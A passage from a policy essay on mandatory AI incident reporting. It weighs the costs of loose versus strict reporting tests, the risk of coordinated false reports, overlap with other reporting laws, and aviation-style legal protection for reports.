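The scheme was less good at distinguishing between them. A parent who had repaid a few thousand euros received the same first payment as one who had lost a home, so some people got more than they had lost while others badly needed the full assessment. Many waited years for it. The €30,000 payment also gave people with weak claims a good reason to apply, and officials also had to make a decision on each of the roughly 27,000 applicants they had not recognised. The government eventually appointed a committee, led by the former MP Chris van Dam,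 to advise on speeding up the work.

A smaller first payment might have avoided some of this. Suppose each of the 1,000 claimants who passes the loose test gets €5,000, and those who also pass the strict test get another €45,000. If everyone who passes the strict test also passes the loose one, the scheme costs €13.35 million, of which €2.55 million goes to people the system did not harm. The number of harmed people who get nothing falls from 200 to 40. But another 160 harmed people get only €5,000, a tenth of what they are due, so the scheme works well only if they have a real chance to present better evidence later.

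### What wider rules would cost

When the loose test is used for reporting, mistaken reports look like a small problem partly because 400 of the 1,000 claimants were right. If only 10 were right, the test would accept nine of their reports and 396 mistaken ones, so about one in 45 accepted reports would be genuine. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar burden inside companies, where staff have to check large numbers of automated alerts.

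Under wider rules, regulators therefore need a quicker way to handle reports than reading them all. They could examine deaths individually and, for the rest, use a test like the one Dai and colleagues developed, which needs only a few facts from each report. They could also read a random sample to estimate how many reports are genuine. These methods would not resolve individual complaints, and people should know that before they report.

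Open channels also attract misuse. Anyone can send a report to VAERS, and opponents of vaccination have for years quoted its raw totals as if each report were a proven injury. The statistical test assumes that reports arrive independently, so a campaign that urged one group to complain could set off a false alarm. Officials should check for sudden bursts of similar reports before acting on an alarm, and publish rates and confirmed findings alongside the totals.

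AFME wants an exemption for incidents already reported under other laws. It also proposed that the EU's form for AI incidents carry the reference number of any related data protection report, and that a future EU reporting hub also accept AI Act reports. Both ideas are sensible and would make wider rules cheaper to follow. They address the complaint about duplicate paperwork better than an exemption does, because an exempt incident never reaches the regulator who could connect it with similar ones at other companies.

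Firms that already keep fewer records because they fear lawsuits may also write vague reports. Aviation has dealt with this problem by keeping safety work separate from blame. International rules require investigators to look into accidents and serious near misses solely to prevent future ones. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to a NASA-run system. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally does not fine them for unintentional violations.

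Copying this for AI would leave claimants with less evidence, but lawmakers could limit the loss by protecting only the report. The company could then write frankly about what went wrong because its analysis would stay out of court. Claimants could still get the chat logs, version histories and test results, just as they could if nobody had filed a report.

Protection alone would probably not produce enough reports. Pilots have a personal interest in safe aircraft because they are on board. Gomez and colleagues argue that AI developers are nearly always the only ones who can see the early signs of an incident and have the least incentive to report it. They conclude that reporting has to be mandatory. This is compatible with protection, because a law can require the report, protect its contents and fine companies that fail to send it.
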